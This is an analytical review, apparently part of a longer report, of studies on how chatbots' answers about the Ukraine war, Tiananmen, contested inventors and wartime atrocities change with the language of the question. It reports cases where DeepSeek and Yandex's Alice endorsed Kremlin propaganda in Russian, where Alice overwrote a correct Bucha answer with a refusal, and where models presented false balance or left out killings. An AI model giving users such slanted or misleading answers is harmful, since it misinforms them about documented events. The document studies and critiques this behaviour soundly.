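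Ordinary journalism would explain his correlations just as well. Polish and Estonian journalists mostly write for readers who support Ukraine, and a model that learns from their articles would pick up that support even if nobody had planted it. Opinion polls, UN votes and aid budgets all reflect the same national mood, so correlations with them can't show whether a model's answers come from deliberate messaging or from everyday news and comment.

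The score for Russian also fits the idea poorly. If Kremlin messaging in the training corpus were the main cause, one would expect Russian to be among the most Russia-leaning languages, but Mandarin leans further toward Russia. This may be because Russian text comes from a mixture of state media, exiles and Ukrainians, whose influences partly cancel out. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis compatible with almost any Russian score.

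Poor comprehension of a language could also produce these differences, without any influence from propaganda. When a model understands a language poorly, its scores may drift towards the middle of the scale regardless of what the statements mean. If it gives 50 to both statements in a pair, the difference is zero. Because every balance is negative, a drift towards zero looks the same in Chupilkin's index as a shift towards Russia. The paired design corrects for a tendency to agree with everything in some languages, since that raises both scores and the subtraction removes it, but it can't correct for a drift towards the middle.

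The countries that Chupilkin names at the Russia-leaning end of the ranking have official languages with very little text on the web, such as Sango, Bambara, Dhivehi, Tamazight and Lao. The Central African Republic's score of −38.25 is the average of its scores in Sango and French, so French must be at about −49, close to the average country. The country's place at the end of the ranking is therefore due entirely to Sango. Chupilkin calls it suggestive that several of these countries have military ties with Russia, but languages with so little text of any kind can contain little Russian propaganda, and their translations are likely to be the worst. Software both produced and checked the translations, and there was no independent test of whether the statements kept their meaning.

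If a share $w$ of the scores were midpoints and the rest matched those in the average country, the balance would shrink from −47.92 to $-47.92\,(1-w)$. This drift would produce Sango's −27.31 if $w$ were 43%, which is plausible for a language in which the models are barely competent.

The same calculation makes drift an unlikely explanation for the gap between Russian and Ukrainian. For drift alone to account for Russian's score of −44.97 against Ukrainian's −70.49, 36% of the Russian scores would have to be midpoints, but Russian is among the languages with the most text on the web, and models handle it well. Mandarin is just as hard to explain this way. Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian have only a few million speakers each, yet their countries have some of the most pro-Ukrainian scores.

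The comparison with aid also suggests that the models' weakness in some languages doesn't explain the whole pattern. If it did, the correlation should be low among the 41 donors, which are mostly European and other wealthy countries whose languages the models know fairly well. Instead, it is the highest of the three. The drift could distort the UN comparison most, because that comparison includes nearly all the countries whose languages have little training text. Poorer countries may both abstain more often and have languages with less text, which would create a correlation even if politics had no influence on the models.

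Both things probably happen. Drift probably accounts for much of the Russia-leaning end of the ranking, but the differences among Ukrainian, Swedish, Russian and Mandarin need to be explained by what people write in those languages or how developers trained the models. Researchers could separate the two fairly easily by giving the models pairs of true and false statements about an uncontroversial subject in all 112 languages and checking whether those scores also move towards the middle in Sango. Chupilkin's scores could help too, since drift would put the Sango answers near 50 on almost every statement, whereas a political influence should affect some topics more than others.

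### Two analyses of one document

*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment that examined the wording of answers, since a score between 0 and 100 captures little of what a user would read. In January 2026, Smirnov asked ChatGPT 5.2 to analyse a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups published in May 2019, days after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. The signatories listed "red lines" for him, including separate negotiations with Russia, delays to joining NATO and the EU, and a reversal of the language laws.

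Smirnov held one conversation in Russian and another in Ukrainian, and gave the model the English version of the document in both. In both conversations, the model first translated the document, then analysed its political meaning, and finally described the signatories, their interests and how their statement differed from typical civil society appeals.

The two analyses agreed on most of the facts, including what kinds of groups had signed the statement and that it addressed both Ukrainians and foreign partners. They differed on whether the groups had a legitimate right to issue it. In Russian, the model called them a "quasi-elite" whose "ideological supervision" replaces the people's mandate, wording that Smirnov compares to Russian state media's descriptions of Western-funded organisations. In Ukrainian, it described them as a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" that restrains power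 from below.

This is a good illustration of framing, but with one document and one conversation per language, Smirnov can't show how typical either answer is. He isn't quite right that the identical source text can't explain the difference, because the model translated the document before analysing it, and a slanted word in the translation could have influenced everything that followed. He also supplied the document as a web address in ChatGPT's ordinary interface, which leaves some doubt about what text the model worked from.

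According to PulseAugur's *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, a machine-written summary, a later version of Smirnov's paper adds Claude Opus and describes the same contrast, which varies in strength between models. If the summary is accurate, the effect is not limited to ChatGPT, though the experiment still covers only one document.

### False claims and false balance

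Unlike Smirnov's signatories, the question of whether Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, allows only one interpretation. Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi, tested claims of this kind in an EU-funded audit from January 2026. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) put seven questions to six chatbots. The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, who shot down the airliner MH17 and whether Ukraine had secret bioweapon laboratories.

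Six chatbots answered the same seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*, a Ukrainian news report, they were ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-4 Fast, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. Two experts rated the 126 answers and largely agreed with each other. That total matches one answer from each chatbot to each question in each language.

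The results for the two non-Western chatbots varied sharply with the language. The counts below convert the published percentages into answers out of seven.

| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All accurate or partly accurate | All accurate or partly accurate | 2 endorsed Kremlin claims, 1 was misleading |
| Alice | 6 refusals | A mixture of refusals and Kremlin claims | 6 endorsed Kremlin claims, no refusals |

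*Russia's war in Ukraine*, a report for Euronews (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), found that 29% of DeepSeek's Russian answers were propaganda and 14% were misleading, but those figures represent only two answers and one answer out of seven. If two of DeepSeek's 21 answers across all languages were propaganda and language had no influence, both would still be in Russian one time in ten. With the misleading answer included, the probability that all three would be in Russian is about one in 38. That is reasonable evidence that language has an effect, but the 29% is a very rough estimate of how often DeepSeek gives propaganda answers in Russian.

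The wording of DeepSeek's answers makes chance less likely. Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth* that, in Russian, DeepSeek called Ukraine's 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation" for "denazifying Ukraine". These are stock phrases of the Russian government. A model could pick up "special military operation" just because it is common in Russian text, and using that name is a matter of framing. But giving "denazification" as the aim of the invasion repeats the Kremlin's justification for it.

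Alice's results are too lopsided for chance to explain, and at least some of the difference between its languages does not come from what the model learned in pretraining. Samokhodskyi recorded Alice writing a correct answer about Bucha in English, which held Russian forces responsible, and then replacing it with a refusal, so some filter must act after the model has written an answer. The recording can't explain the answers in Russian, where Alice endorsed the Kremlin's claims and refused nothing.

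The four Western chatbots did much better. Samokhodskyi puts their accuracy at 86% to 95% and found no answer that endorsed propaganda outright. The percentages must combine all three languages, because 95% matches 20 correct answers out of 21 but no possible score on the seven answers in a single language. They therefore can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude was less accurate in Russian than in Ukrainian.

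Samokhodskyi mainly criticizes the Western chatbots for what he calls "bothsidesism", or presenting clear facts as a matter of competing perspectives. He counted it in one to four of each chatbot's 21 answers (5% to 19%). Some of these answers must also have counted as accurate, because a chatbot with four of them has only 17 others (81%), and the lowest accuracy he reports is higher than that.

His best-known example is Grok's answer that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi objects that the European Court of Human Rights and UN investigations have documented Russia's aggression, so such an answer creates unwarranted doubt. His case is strong on who invaded whom, but "provoked" raises earlier events in a way that "invaded" doesn't, and Nilsson-Julien's longer quotation shows that the answer also included a call for "verifiable historical facts". The raters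 had to decide when background becomes an excuse, so these counts depend more on judgment than the counts of Alice's refusals.

In his articles, Samokhodskyi draws large conclusions from the audit and describes the chatbots as instruments of "cognitive warfare". On his page about the method, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, he sets the more modest goal of evaluating accountability and bias, without trying to prove intent or infer causes. That goal better suits an experiment with seven questions.

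### Leanings that do not depend on the query language

An answer can get every fact right and still follow one side's account. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) tested for this in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*. They wrote neutral English statements about events and paired each with texts about the same event from Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented news outlets and Telegram channels. Then they prompted several models about the events and measured whether each output was closer in meaning to the Russian-oriented or the Ukrainian-oriented text.

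Measures of this kind usually convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and then calculate the distance between the lists. Researchers can't tell from the distance alone why an output is closer to one side, so Shabat and colleagues also looked for five features of propaganda: the framing narrative, emotional manipulation, claims about the credibility of sources, appeals to group identity, and the choice of place names. Each model had its own leaning and mix of these features, which stayed stable when the researchers changed the prompt. Standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect them.

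Shabat and colleagues used event statements only in English, so their results are not evidence about the effect of query language. Their labels "Russian" and "Ukrainian" refer to the narratives that they compared with the models' output. A model could lean towards the Russian narrative in English and answer no differently when a user switches to Russian. Only Chupilkin, Smirnov and Samokhodskyi varied the language of the question.

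Their result still matters for comparisons between languages because, if models have stable leanings of their own, a Russian answer from one company's chatbot and a Ukrainian answer from another's could differ for reasons unrelated to language. The country rankings from Chupilkin's three models are only moderately similar, with rank correlations between 0.591 and 0.764, although the link with opinion, votes and aid has the same direction in all three. The finding on accuracy also suggests that Samokhodskyi's ratings could miss much of what changes in a correct answer.

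### The direction and size of the gap

In all three experiments that varied the query language, answers in Russian were less favourable to Ukraine, or to its pro-Western groups, than answers in Ukrainian. This matches the airstrike study, where answers in the attacker's language were easier on the attacker. The pattern also appears in models from 2025 and 2026, so it is not limited to GPT-3.5.

The studies disagree on how large the effect of language is, and only Chupilkin's experiment is large enough to estimate it. In the three Western models he tested, switching from Ukrainian to Russian shifts agreement by about 13 points out of 100 per statement, but their answers still favor Ukraine. A shift of that size could easily change the tone of an answer without making it false. This fits the contrast between Smirnov's two analyses, and it fits Samokhodskyi's results, in which the Western chatbots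 did not endorse propaganda. With DeepSeek and Alice, changing the language was sometimes enough to replace a correct answer with the Kremlin's version.

The experiments also differ in which language stands out. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were alike, but its Russian answers differed. In Chupilkin's models, the scores in Russian are close to the average country's, and the scores in Ukrainian are far from it. Smirnov compared only two languages, so his results can't show which one is unusual for ChatGPT. An explanation of DeepSeek's answers therefore has to account for Kremlin phrases in Russian, while an explanation of Chupilkin's scores mainly has to account for unusually strong support for Ukraine in Ukrainian.

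## Answers about protests and contested history

Historians have established what happened in many older events, so researchers can check a model's answer against the historical record as well as against the same model's answer in another language. They have done this in several experiments on contested history. There is much less evidence on protests, and it consists mostly of single examples, the best known about Tiananmen Square.

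### Tiananmen in English and in two Chinese scripts

On 4 June 1989, the Chinese army sent tanks and troops against peaceful, student-led protests in Beijing for political reform that had lasted for weeks. The army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?* compares ChatGPT's 2023 descriptions of the event in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones.

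| Query language | ChatGPT's description | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| English | "A violent crackdown on pro-democracy protesters in Beijing", and a "massacre" | Includes the protest, its aim and the violence |
| Chinese, traditional characters | A "political demonstration" | Includes the protest but not the violence |
| Chinese, simplified characters | "A political crisis" | Includes neither |

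None of these descriptions is false, but the two Chinese ones leave out the killing, which is the main reason people remember the date. Radio Free Asia picked out only these descriptions, and the full answers may have contained more.

Single answers about Tiananmen are also unreliable. Radio Free Asia's *'Little Pinks' use AI in Tiananmen Square massacre debate* describes two answers that ChatGPT gave in English about the same photograph on the same day. In the morning it agreed that the photograph showed the 1989 protests, but in the afternoon it placed the photograph at a 1976 massacre in Thailand and rejected any link with Tiananmen. If the afternoon question had been in Chinese, the change would have looked like an effect of language.

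There is also little evidence on Ukraine's Euromaidan protests, though DeepSeek called them a "coup" in Russian in Samokhodskyi's audit. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), which tests open-weight models with Russian disinformation, describes a Russian state claim about older history, that Ukraine is an artificial nation created by Soviet administrators. The larger studies of query language mostly cover government policy, past wars and older history.

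### Questions about China and the United States

Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, asked GPT-3.5 the same 717 questions in English and simplified Chinese. They based 533 of them on official documents in which the American and Chinese governments criticise each other, such as their reports on human rights. The other 184 were trivia questions about natural science, which should have the same answer in every language.

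Zhou and Zhang read each pair of answers and decided whether their contents agreed. They also trained a classifier to rate the sentiment of each answer as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and averaged the ratings.

| Questions | Pairs that agree | Sentiment in English | Sentiment in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 85% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Problems in the United States | 83% | −0.33 | −0.32 |
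| Problems in China | 73% | −0.56 | −0.16 |

Science questions provide a baseline for how often the model's Chinese and English answers disagree when politics isn't involved. Answers about the United States disagreed about as often as answers about science, but answers about China disagreed much more often. In 58 of the 73 conflicting pairs about China, the Chinese-language answer was more favorable to the country. For example, the model said in Chinese that children with rural household registration have equal access to urban state schools, but said in English that the registration system excludes them. In 40 of the 73 pairs, the answers conflicted over facts, as in this example. In another 20 they gave opposite opinions, and in the other 13 the model avoided the question in Chinese.

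Zhou and Zhang conclude that the model may have a "political identity" in each language, which makes it more tolerant of its "own" country. Their results support this only for Chinese, because answers about the United States were equally negative in both languages. The English answers were more negative about China than about the United States, but the questions about each country concerned different problems, some of which may be worse than others.

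The experiment used one answer per question at temperature zero. GPT-4 gave the same overall pattern, but both models are now several generations old.

### Who invented the radio?

The largest study of contested history, *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 much newer models in June 2026 on 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. For instance, Russia credits Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. Guey and colleagues asked in 12 languages and collected 75,896 answers. A model judge recorded which of the rival inventors each answer named, and a second judge agreed with 98% of those decisions.

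The models named Popov in 85% of answers in Russian, 37 percentage points more often than in the other languages. They named Bi Sheng, a Chinese pioneer of movable type, 19 points more often in Chinese, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often in Portuguese. Marconi, Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers in every language.

Guey and colleagues estimate that asking in an inventor's own national language multiplies the odds that an answer names the inventor by 1.80, with a 95% range from 1.33 to 2.43. The odds are the probability of a mention divided by the probability of no mention. This increase would raise the share of answers that name an inventor from 50% to 64%, but from 98% to only 99%. The language of the question therefore matters most for inventors who are less well known in the rest of the world.

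Many prompts named two rivals and asked which of them was the inventor, though the number of such prompts varied by dispute. A question that already contains Popov's name will usually get an answer that mentions him, whatever the language, so the gap is probably larger than 37 points when the question names nobody.

The models presented the credit as disputed in 60% of all answers and named one inventor as settled fact, without mentioning a rival, in only 5%, so an answer that mentions an inventor doesn't necessarily endorse his claim. Someone who asks in Russian is more likely to learn that Popov has a claim, which is arguably better than getting an English answer that leaves him out.

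### Atrocities and national history

When models answer questions about mass killings, the differences between languages do not always favour the speakers' own side. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, checked answers about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War against a summary of the findings of Western and Ukrainian historians. In September 2023 they put 74 prompts to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and got 666 answers.

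Even the best combinations of chatbot and language were fully accurate only about half the time. Bard did worst in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, at around 30% or less. On atrocities against Ukrainians, ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian but did substantially better in other languages. If it simply repeated each nation's memory of its own suffering, it should have done well on these questions in Ukrainian.

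Some errors did fit a national version of history. In Ukrainian, Bard claimed that Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected Nazi ideas. It also claimed that Ukrainians took part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that Bard invented details because it had too little Ukrainian text to draw on. They collected one answer per prompt, so their percentages include an unknown amount of random variation.

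In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) measured how often models change their answers when asked the same question again in the same language. They asked 13 models to judge 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English, and repeated the yes-or-no version four times. Models gave the same answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. They contradicted themselves in the rest, roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

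Some differences between languages are too large for this to explain. Nearly all models agreed in every language that the regime of Ion Antonescu, Romania's wartime dictator, was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust. But on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, the agreement score in Hungarian was 0.38, which matches 5 of the 13 models siding with the overall majority. In Russian, the statement that communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable" scored 0.15, or 2 of the 13. The Hungarian result is more convincing, because translation can easily soften a word as strong as "irrefutable".

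### Choosing between two national viewpoints

The main evidence against a strong effect of language comes from *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* by Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025). They collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, mostly from the eighteenth to the early twenty-first century. Each event was one on which two countries from a group of four (the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union) disagreed. For each event they prepared a neutral description and a statement of each country's viewpoint, partly using language models. For the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint is that US aid to the government was a defence of democracy, and the Soviet viewpoint is that it was interference.

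Each model had to choose one viewpoint, reject both as incorrect or misleading, or accept both as equally correct. Salnikov and colleagues tested two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick), the Chinese Qwen2.5 72B and the Russian GigaChat-Max. They wrote the prompts in English and translated them into Russian, French and Chinese with Google Translate.

They report only "marginal" differences between languages and conclude that the models' positions are stable, but their tables show larger changes than "marginal" suggests. The counts below, converted from their percentages, are the number of events out of 109 for which a model called both viewpoints equally correct.

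| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GigaChat-Max | 8 | 14 | 15 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24 | 27 | 39 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52 | 57 | 56 | 87 |

In French, three of the four models chose a side much less often. A French national viewpoint is an unlikely reason, since France is not one of the four countries. The translation may be the reason, though this is only a guess. The French word *également* means both "equally" and "also", and "both positions are also correct" is easier to accept than "both positions are equally correct".

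The models chose the Soviet viewpoint more often when asked in Russian than in English. The Soviet Union was a party to 65 of the events, which makes 260 choices across the four models. They chose the Soviet viewpoint 51 times in English and 78 times in Russian, while their choices of the opposing viewpoint fell from 121 to 91. When Salnikov and colleagues added an instruction to avoid bias, the Soviet count was 54 in English and 73 in Russian, so the shift is probably not a fluke of one run. Asking in Chinese had little effect on how often the models chose China's viewpoint, which they did 80 times out of 248 in English and 87 times in Chinese.

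The conclusion that language seldom changes which side a model chooses therefore holds well for Chinese, less well for Russian and poorly for French. Even the Russian shift is small compared with the effect of a direct instruction. When the English prompt told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, each chose China's viewpoint for at least 13 of the 14 events that set China against the United States. Without the instruction, they chose it for two or three.

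### Why a choice can stay the same while an answer changes

Salnikov and colleagues described the event in the prompt and set out both countries' viewpoints, so the models needed almost no other information to answer. Facts that a model recalls more easily in Russian than in English therefore had little chance to affect the result. When a user asks who invented the radio, by contrast, the model has to supply the names itself and may leave out Popov.

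A choice among four options can also miss differences in degree. Chupilkin's models favoured Ukraine less strongly in Russian than in Ukrainian, but a forced choice would usually have shown no change. The required format may also have affected the answers. Salnikov and colleagues asked for JSON, a rigid data format, and *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that models distort history less in JSON records, fact checks and textbook entries than in social media posts or commemorative speeches.

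However, open questions do not always reveal more. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked five models several types of question about four East Asian disputes, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. One dispute concerned the "comfort women", whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. When asked what it thought of a dispute, Bllossom, a Korean model, gave a neutral or unusable answer 12 times out of 16. It did so only 2 times out of 48 when asked to judge as a historian, mark a statement true or false, or choose a country.

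Much of this apparent contradiction arises because the studies measured different things. Kim and Kim counted which country an answer supported, and a cautious answer to an open-ended question supports neither. Guey and colleagues counted whom an answer mentioned, which can change with the language even when every answer calls the matter disputed. Zhou and Zhang compared the full content of two answers and found conflicts in 25% of open-ended political questions and 18% of yes-or-no questions.

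### Models from different countries

Some comparisons change the model but not the language. Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025), an opinion piece, describes a small test of two American and two Chinese models. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek who caused the Armenian genocide, and both named the Ottoman Empire under the Committee of Union and Progress, its ruling party at the time. Their agreement does not show how either model would answer in Turkish.

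Kim and Kim varied both the model and the language of the question. In the disputes they tested, the Korean model, Bllossom, mostly supported Korea even when the question was in another language, while the Chinese model leaned towards China less consistently. On the comfort women, Bllossom took Korea's side in two of three constrained answers in both Japanese and Korean. But Kim and Kim collected one answer to each question and tested four small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

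The effect of language can also depend on the model. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared 7,200 answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In DeepSeek's answers, anti-American sentiment was about half as common in traditional as in simplified Chinese, and almost absent in English. The language model used to judge the answers found no anti-American sentiment in OpenAI's, whether in English or either form of Chinese.

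A developer's nationality did not reliably predict which side its model took in the experiment by Salnikov and colleagues. On the 25 events that set the Soviet Union against the United States, the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American viewpoint 16 times and the Soviet one 7 times when asked in English. When asked in Russian, it chose the American viewpoint 12 times and the Soviet one 9 times.

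## The view that answers repeat unequal news coverage

The simplest explanation for these differences is that the model reproduces an imbalance in news coverage. This imbalance can arise without lies or censorship, because journalists write for their own readers, and newspapers on the two sides of a war tend to report different events and quote different officials.

Coverage can be unequal in three ways, each with its own effect on the answers:

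- A language may have little text of any kind, which makes the model worse at most tasks in that language.
- It may have plenty of text but few reports of the event, so the model can't recall the event or its death toll.
- Its reports may give a lower toll or blame someone else, and the model repeats what they contain.

### Accuracy and the number of documents

The link between few reports and poor recall is the best supported, though the evidence comes from trivia questions rather than questions about wars. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model answers a question correctly more often when more of its training documents contain the answer. *Long-tail knowledge* means facts that appear in very few of those documents.

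To count the documents, the researchers used a program that finds the people, places and things named in a text and gives each one an identifier, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The method is rough. When they read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

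The largest version of BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained roughly ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when the data contained ten thousand. Other models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. To test directly whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large English corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model already answered badly. The deletions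 removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training overall, but the researchers judged that this made it only slightly worse.

The number of documents that mentioned a question's subject, or the number that mentioned its answer, did not predict accuracy when fewer than five documents mentioned both. By analogy, thousands of Hebrew pages about Gaza City would do little to help a model recall the death toll of one strike there. The model would need pages that report the strike and its toll together.

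These models are old, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively. *RPDR* (2026), which tests a way of helping models with such questions, still describes rare facts as a weakness and says models tend to confuse them with more popular ones. It cites earlier work for both points, including Kandpal and colleagues, so neither is a new measurement.

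Kandpal and colleagues worked only in English, which is the bigger limitation for this view. BLOOM is multilingual, but they did not examine whether documents in other languages helped it. Applying their result to differences between query languages is therefore an inference.

### The shelling of Orsava in two languages

The invented shelling of Orsava shows how the inference works. Suppose that 20 people died, and that the corpus contains 4,000 documents in the town's language that give a toll for the shelling but only 12 in the army's language. All these numbers are invented. A straight line through BLOOM's two figures gives a rough rule for the percentage of correct answers, where $n$ is the number of relevant documents:

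$$\text{accuracy} \approx 15 + 10\log_{10} n$$

The rule gives 51% in the town's language and 26% in the army's. It assumes that documents in one language do nothing for answers in the other. If a foreign document counts for some fraction of a document in the query language, the results change considerably:

| Value of a foreign document | Effective documents in the army's language | Accuracy in the army's language | Gap between the languages |
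|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 26% | 25 points |
| 1% | 52 | 32% | 19 points |
| 10% | 412 | 41% | 10 points |
| Same as a local one | 4,012 | 51% | None |

Accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the number of documents grows tenfold, so even weak transfer between languages closes much of the gap. Unequal coverage is therefore a good explanation mainly for facts that hardly transfer. Rare facts seem to transfer this poorly. In the experiment by Oji and colleagues, facts about subjects rare in the English text almost never carried over to Persian. The results on inventors also fit this explanation. The press of many countries has written about Marconi, and he appeared in nearly every answer in every language, while mentions of Popov depended heavily on whether the question was in Russian.

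A shortage of documents can explain errors and denials, but it can't explain why the errors favour one side. A model trained on few documents could just as easily give a toll that is too high. For the errors to favour one side, the reports themselves have to differ between languages. Suppose 8 of the 12 documents in the army's language repeat an army spokesman's figure of 9 dead and the other 4 give 20, while 3,600 of the 4,000 in the town's language give 20. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the figure of 9 in two-thirds of its answers in the army's language, and 20 in nine-tenths of its answers in the town's. At a temperature below 1, it would give the more common figure in each language even more often.

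### How much text each language has

Estimates of how much training text a language contributes usually start with Common Crawl, because so many training corpora draw on it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, lists recent Common Crawl shares for English, Chinese and Arabic. The Russian share below dates from 2021 and comes from *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025).

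News may be distributed across languages differently from other text. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processed Common Crawl's separate news archive, which holds 1.357 billion articles collected between August 2016 and April 2026. The news-archive percentages in the table come from that paper's article counts. The last column gives whole-web estimates from OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, updated in April 2026.

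| Language | Pages in Common Crawl | Articles in its news archive | Estimated pages on the whole web |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1% | 37.5% | 20.1% |
| Russian | 6.0% (2021) | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 1.2% | 19.0% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 2.4% | 3.7% |

Turkish makes up 3.3% of the news archive and an estimated 1.1% of the whole web. Hebrew, Ukrainian and Kurdish are not among the 15 largest languages in the archive, so each must make up less than 1.2% of its articles.

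If the estimates for the whole web are right, English's share of Common Crawl is about twice its share of the web, while Chinese's is only about a quarter of its share. Common Crawl acknowledges a bias towards English. A language's share of the crawl matters more for a model's answers than its share of the web, since a model can't learn from pages that no crawler collected. Developers then filter the crawl in their own ways, so the crawl's figures are only a rough guide to a model's training data.

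Speaker numbers are a poor guide to any of these figures. Burkert and colleagues put Arabic at 370 million speakers and Czech at 10 million, yet Czech has 1.15% of Common Crawl's pages, nearly twice the Arabic share. This weakens one of the controls in the airstrike study, where Steinert and Kazenwadel used speaker numbers to argue that Hebrew has much less training text than Arabic. The two amounts could be much closer than speaker numbers suggest.

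Kurdish text is especially hard to count. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their test because it has two competing standards, Kurmanji and Sorani, and two writing systems. *FineWeb2* (2025), an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, contains about 555,000 documents in Sorani (Central Kurdish), compared with 13.5 million in Lithuanian, which has only a few million speakers. The airstrike questions were in Kurmanji, so the Sorani count is weak evidence about them. Counts for small languages also depend on the software used to identify the language. Lazzaroni and colleagues ran two such programs over the news archive, and for Eastern Mari, a language of Russia, one found 6,612 articles and the other 66,556.

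The total amount of text in a language probably affects a model's general skill in that language more than its knowledge of one airstrike. Burkert and colleagues found that how well models translate into and out of a language has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that language's share of Common Crawl. Poor general skill could make answers on any subject vague or confused, but it can't explain the lower tolls in both attackers' languages unless Hebrew has more training text than Arabic.

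### How coverage of a war differs

Articles in one language can also come from outlets in different countries. The news archive has 88.3 million articles in Russian, but Lazzaroni and colleagues attribute only 48.1 million articles in all languages to outlets in Russia. At least 40 million of the Russian-language articles must therefore come from outlets elsewhere or of unknown origin. The archive has too few Ukrainian-language articles to account for all 19.9 million published by outlets in Ukraine, so at least a fifth of those must be in other languages. If models repeat coverage, their Russian answers about the war should reflect this mixture of sources. That would fit the unremarkable score for Russian in Chupilkin's experiment.

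The two sides of a war have reasons to report deaths differently. Summing up earlier research, Steinert and Kazenwadel write that attackers want to play down deaths to avoid opposition at home and sanctions abroad, while groups under attack want sympathy and may exaggerate the number. Danger, blocked roads and power cuts also keep reporters away, and violence in rural areas gets less coverage. An attack in a remote area may therefore get only a few local reports, probably in the language spoken there.

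There is little data on how unequally the airstrikes were covered, because Steinert and Kazenwadel could examine only one side's press in each conflict. The most direct support for the view comes from their search of Turkish news, which found a death toll for only one of 50 strikes. But they searched for the Turkish word for "airstrike" together with the place name, so they could have missed an article about an "operation" that "neutralised" militants. Such an article would still be coverage of the strike, and a model could learn its account without learning that anyone died.

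The Arabic results fit this explanation less well, because the death tolls in the model's answers were well above those in Arabic newspapers. The higher figures could have come from blogs and social media posts, but Steinert and Kazenwadel did not look for death tolls there.

Unequal coverage explains differences in framing better than differences in death tolls. A single airstrike in a village may appear in only a handful of documents, but the words a country's press uses for a war appear in many thousands, which gives a model many examples to learn from. The phrase "special military operation" in Russian answers may be an example. Unequal coverage does not explain why the phrase is so common in Russian text, and a government may have required it.

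### Counting reports of the same event

The main weakness of this view is that its evidence joins two separate findings. Kandpal and colleagues counted training documents, and Steinert and Kazenwadel compared languages, but neither study did both. Oji and colleagues controlled what a model learned in each language, but they tested general facts about people and places. A direct test would count the reports of each event in each language of the training corpus and compare these counts with the model's answers.

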